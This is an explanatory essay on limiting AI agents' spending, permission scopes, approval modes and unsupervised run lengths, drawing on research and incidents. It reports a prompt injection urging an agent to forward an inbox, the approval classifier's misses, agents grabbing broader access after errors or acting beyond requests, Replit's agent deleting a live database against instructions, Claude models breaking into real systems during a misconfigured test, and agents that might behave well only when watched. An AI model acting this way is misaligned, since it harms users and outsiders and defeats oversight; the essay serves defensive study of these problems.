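A tight cap on each purchase can increase total spending. Suppose a supplier charges the shop $1.50 a can for small orders and $1 a can for orders of 500. With a cap of $200 per purchase, the AI can't place the $500 order. To get 500 cans, it has to place four orders of 125 at $187.50 each, which brings the total to $750. The shop would save a third by allowing the larger purchase and limiting the monthly total instead.

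Asking the user to approve more purchases has drawbacks too. Goodwin notes that having users review a merchant's terms before every purchase would reduce risk but make the service less attractive. People also stop reading the requests. Willison, writing about coding agents, calls this "confirmation fatigue" and argues that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make agents safe. The Citigroup trader who overrode hundreds of warnings without scrolling through them is an extreme example.

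Goodwin recommends asking for approval only for riskier purchases, such as those from an unusual merchant or for an unusual amount. If the shop's AI makes 100 purchases a month and 95 of them cost less than $50, asking only about the others reduces the requests from 100 to five, which the manager is more likely to read. But the 95 small purchases could still add up to almost $4,750, and the AI could avoid asking by splitting a $200 order into five smaller ones. The shop would therefore also need a monthly budget to limit total spending while still allowing small purchases without approval.

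## How much access an AI agent is given

An AI agent's permission scope is the set of data, tools and operations it may use. A broader scope lets the agent do more, so scope is a kind of size, but it isn't a number. A monthly budget can limit an agent's purchases because every purchase adds to the same total, whereas access has no such total.

One scope of access is at least as large as another if it includes everything in the other. Suppose the shop's AI could have permission to read all the shop's mail, to delete one file, to do both, or to do neither. Having both permissions is more access than having either one alone, and having either one is more than having none. But permission to read all the mail is neither more nor less access than permission to delete one file, because reading exposes private messages, deleting destroys something, and neither permission includes the other.

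The economists' cap therefore doesn't apply here. The manager could allow the AI only one permission at a time, but that would treat permission to delete the customer list the same as permission to check the weather. The other option is to give the AI a menu of permitted operations.

### Permissions that can't be ranked

Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, used the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish to measure how often a task has no single smallest permission scope that would do the job. Xu counted one scope as smaller than another only if the larger one allowed everything the smaller one did. There was no single smallest scope for 30–33% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, through which programs reach data such as mail and files, and for 3.2% of tasks in Google's services. Xu built the tasks from the way each company groups its operations, so the shares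 could differ for the work people give to agents.

One such task is reading basic information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. Either of two permissions is enough.

| Permission | Operations allowed | Operations that change something | Services reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access to BigQuery | 286 | 144 | 10 |
| Read-only access to Google's cloud platform | 565 | 61 | 27 |

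A company that mainly fears leaks might prefer the first, and one that mainly fears damage might prefer the second. Microsoft rates its permissions on a scale from 1 to 4, but the scale often can't settle such cases. For one task, it gives level 4 both to a permission that reaches 355 operations and to one that reaches 11.

### When one permission multiplies another

Adding a permission can also make the existing ones more dangerous. If the shop's AI can read 1,000 messages but can't send anything, it can't pass them on. If it can also write to 50 contacts, it can send any of those messages to any of those people, which makes 50,000 possible combinations. Letting it write only to the manager cuts the number to 1,000.

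*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that depends on an agent being able to both read and send mail. A user asks the agent to summarize recent mail, and one message contains a prompt injection telling the agent to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. An agent that can read mail but not send it can't comply, even if the message fools it.

Permissions can also combine across agents. If one agent can copy customer records into a shared folder and another can send files from that folder to suppliers, together they could leak records that neither could leak alone. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes checking for such combinations when a company designs its agents. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, would limit each agent by its role and current task and also prohibit some combinations outright.

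### Least privilege

The usual rule for deciding how much access to give is the principle of least privilege, which the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated in 1975. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) quotes their advice that every program and user should have "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They also wanted access denied by default, but coding agents often start with access to the files, passwords and network connection of whoever installed them.

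How small the smallest scope is depends on how finely the system can divide permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several places to set a limit:

- The tools that the agent can see, and whether the current step needs the one it picks.
- The details of each call, such as the recipient or the amount.
- The data that a tool returns.
- The access that a sub-agent receives.

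Sharma, Jiang and colleagues point out in *PAuth* that an ordinary permission to transfer money covers any transfer, even if the user only asked the agent to send $100 to Bob. A permission for that one transfer would fix both the action and its size.

Restricting an AI agent's access can lower its success rate and raise its costs. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, first with full access to their computer and then with strict limits. The limits allowed only listed network addresses, made most files read-only and removed administrator rights. Under them, success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and costs rose by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate but the largest rise in costs, while GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest rise in costs and an 18-point drop in success rate.

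Seven of the tasks became impossible, which could account for up to 7.9 points of the loss. The agents also received no warning of the limits and found them only when something failed. Davidovich and colleagues applied the same limits to every task, so the results show the loss from a general lockdown. A scope fitted to each task should cause a smaller loss, since by definition it includes everything the task needs.

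### Who grants the access

A person can set an agent's access beforehand, the agent can ask for more as it works, or software can approve or deny its requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers all three options, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*.

| Arrangement | In Claude Code |
|---|---|
| A person decides beforehand | Rules allow certain actions, block them or require a question |
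| The agent asks | In Manual mode, Claude stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network |
| Software decides | In auto mode, a second model called the classifier reviews actions in place of the user |

Users can combine these. A rule that blocks an action applies in every mode, and Anthropic checks it before a request reaches the classifier. In recent versions, sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode unless the user or their organization has chosen otherwise.

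Anthropic introduced auto mode in Claude Code to reduce confirmation fatigue. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of Claude's requests. The approval rate for dangerous actions could be different, since most requests are presumably harmless.

Claude can read files and edit those inside the project without review by the classifier, because a developer can see and undo the edits. For other actions, the classifier checks the user's request and the action Claude is about to take. It doesn't see Claude's explanations, so they can't affect whether it approves the action. After three refusals in a row or 20 in total, the session stops and prompts a person for input.

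In Anthropic's tests, auto mode blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it also let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone dangerously beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true share of dangerous actions let through could be from about 9% to 30%. The current classifier uses a newer model, so its results may differ. Anthropic calls auto mode an improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks, but possibly worse for those who review every action carefully.

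Most of the misses happened because the classifier identified an action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) doesn't authorize overwriting the project's shared history. The user has authorized a kind of action without saying how far it may go, so the classifier has to infer the limit.

### Working out the scope from the task

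Software can also calculate a scope from the user's request. *Progent* does this with rules about which tools an agent may call and with what details. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

1. A language model reads the request and writes the first rules, which allow the agent only to search for Alice's email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent mail on the user's Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes rules that also allow reading mail and posting to Slack. This expands the scope, so it needs approval.
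3. The agent finds the user's Slack name, and the model narrows the rules so that the agent can post only to that name. This takes effect automatically.
4. A malicious message asks the agent to forward the inbox. If the model falls for it and proposes to allow sending mail, that is another expansion, which the approver can refuse.

An ordinary program, not the language model, determines whether a rule change expands what the agent is allowed to do. New rules P′ automatically replace the current rules P only if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), where A(P) is the set of actions that rules P allow.

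Shi and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks with planted attacks.

| How the rules change during a task | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No rules | 39.9% |
| The first rules stay fixed | 2.5% |
| Software approves every expansion | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first rules and every expansion | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report that the agents did their legitimate tasks about as well as before. An older defence that could only allow or remove whole tools blocked fewer attacks and reduced task success more. On a second set of tests, *Progent* cut successful attacks from 70.3% to 3.9%. Only 6% of rule changes needed approval, so a person would have few requests to read. However, the reviewer in the test was presumably more careful than the average Claude Code user.

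These results concern outsiders who plant instructions, so they are weaker evidence about an agent that oversteps on its own. The language model that writes the rules could also make them too broad without any attack. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) adds that nobody has tested such designs in software repositories, where ordinary documentation often contains real commands.

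Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, leave the language model out of the calculation. The agent submits a plan, and a program picks the permissions that minimize

Σ c(v) · x(v),

where x(v) is 1 if the agent gets permission v and 0 if it doesn't, and c(v) is the number of operations that v allows. The chosen permissions must cover every step of the plan. The user then approves them once, for the session or permanently. For the BigQuery task, this rule would choose the permission with 286 operations, although it can change more than twice as many things as the other. The cost c(v) decides which danger counts, and someone has to choose it.

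Language models were worse at this calculation. On tasks that involved several applications, GPT-5 allowed 12% more operations than necessary, and Qwen3, a smaller open model, allowed 119% more. Companies also request too much access. Zhu and colleagues found six overly broad connections between ChatGPT or Claude and other services. For example, ChatGPT's connection to Gmail included permission to change and delete mail, though its interface only offered a way to read it.

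Zhu and colleagues measured how small the scopes were and how much time the calculation added (1–6%), but not how many attacks the method stopped or whether agents still finished their tasks. The smallest scope for a bad plan also still includes the bad steps. If a malicious email leads the agent to plan a deletion, the program will request permission to delete, and the user has to notice the problem.

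An agent's access can be too broad and too narrow at once. Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, asked models to write file permissions for 120 tasks. Leading models often left out files the task needed while granting access to sensitive files it didn't need, and more reasoning time didn't fix this. Models did better when they first listed everything the task might need and then checked each item separately.

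### Do models take more access than they need?

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three narrow tools and three broad ones, any of which could complete it. Six models used a broad tool before trying all the narrow ones in more than 30% of cases. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in fewer than 10%.

Failures led models to use tools with more access. The narrow tools sometimes returned temporary errors, such as a lost connection, that had nothing to do with permissions. GPT-5.2 started with a broad tool in only 5 cases, but switched to one in 13 cases after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. This looks more like misreading the error than an attempt to gain power, but the agent ends up with the extra access either way.

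Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably help. It made one model far safer on a standard test of harmful behaviour, yet that model's use of broad tools rose from 50% to 61%. Training aimed at this habit worked better, cutting the rate for Qwen3-8B from 65% to 27%. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, found that labelling the tools also lowered the rate, by up to 19.3 percentage points. On most models, though, labels alone mainly delayed the switch to broad tools until the narrow ones had failed, and adding an instruction to use the least access worked better.

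Xu's results look more favourable. Six leading models chose among permissions for Microsoft Graph tasks, with instructions to grant as little extra access as possible. In 99% of 1,708 decisions, they avoided any permission that contained a smaller one sufficient for the task. But in 22%, they chose a permission that another option matched or beat on all four of Xu's measures of risk. The models saw all the options side by side and had no failing tools to deal with, so the 99% probably overstates how restrained they would be during a difficult job.

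Agents also use access they already have for things nobody asked for. In Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), *Overeager Coding Agents*, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was allowed to touch, but it overstepped in 17.1% of the same harmless tasks without that statement. *SNARE* (2026) found such behaviour in about one in five harmless tasks across a range of agents and models.

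### Deleted data and an open connection

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database after the customer had told it to change nothing. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called this unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate live databases from development databases.

The agent's choice was wrong whatever access it had, because it went against a direct instruction. But if the agent had only had access to a development copy, the same choice would have destroyed only test data. The customer's instruction couldn't block any action, and neither could the order limit in the prompt of Anthropic's office shop.

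Anthropic's records include milder cases. In one, Claude misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a project's code) from a shared server. In another, it tried to alter the structure of a live database. In an example based on these records, a user asks an agent to clean up "old branches" and may have meant only the copies on their own computer. If so, the agent chooses the right kind of action but applies it too widely by deleting branches on the server too. Giving the agent permission to delete only local copies would prevent this harm even if it still misunderstood the request.

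A larger failure to limit access happened in tests of cybersecurity skills. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into outsiders' real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given them a working internet connection.

Outsiders were affected because of the error. The models had been assigned to attack simulated systems, and in a closed simulation the same actions would have harmed nobody. Anthropic still judged the models' behaviour misaligned because the models dismissed evidence that the systems were real and recklessly continued, though it found no attempt to hide what they were doing. A model that stopped at the first sign that a target was real would have limited the damage, but closing the connection would have protected outsiders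 whatever the model decided.

### How long an agent may act alone

How long an agent runs without supervision is another kind of size. If each action has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, a run of 20 actions has a 2% chance of causing it at least once, and a run of 1,000 has a 63% chance. Auto mode makes runs longer because Claude can take many more actions before a person checks its work.

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) proposes limiting how many actions in a row an advanced agent may take without human involvement. The limit is set in actions rather than hours because a fast agent can do a great deal in an hour. It would rise with experience. If runs of up to 49 actions are known to carry very low risk, agents could take 50, since one more action would presumably add little risk. Runs of thousands or millions of optimized actions would remain prohibited until similar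 evidence existed for them.

The main attraction of basing rules on an agent's actions is that actions are easy to count, whereas Osogami considers it impractical to measure impact in complex settings. Laws that single out AI systems by the computing power used to train them, as the EU's AI Act does, miss abilities that come from reasoning during use.

Osogami is concerned with human extinction and other irreversible catastrophes, and presents the rule about one extra action as the simplest form of the idea. Osogami intends the proposal to supplement work on impact penalties and other safety methods, and still considers that work crucial. The proposal assumes that each action is harmless by itself under normal conditions, because developers can identify and remove the harmful ones. Coding agents don't meet that assumption, since a single command can delete a live database.

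Osogami also warns that an agent might behave well until a certain date or whenever it recognizes a test. A long record of harmless short runs would then be poor evidence that the next one will be harmless. Counting actions also gets harder when agents work together. Twenty agents with a limit of 50 actions each can take 1,000 in total, so a regulator would need to decide which agents' actions belong to the same run.
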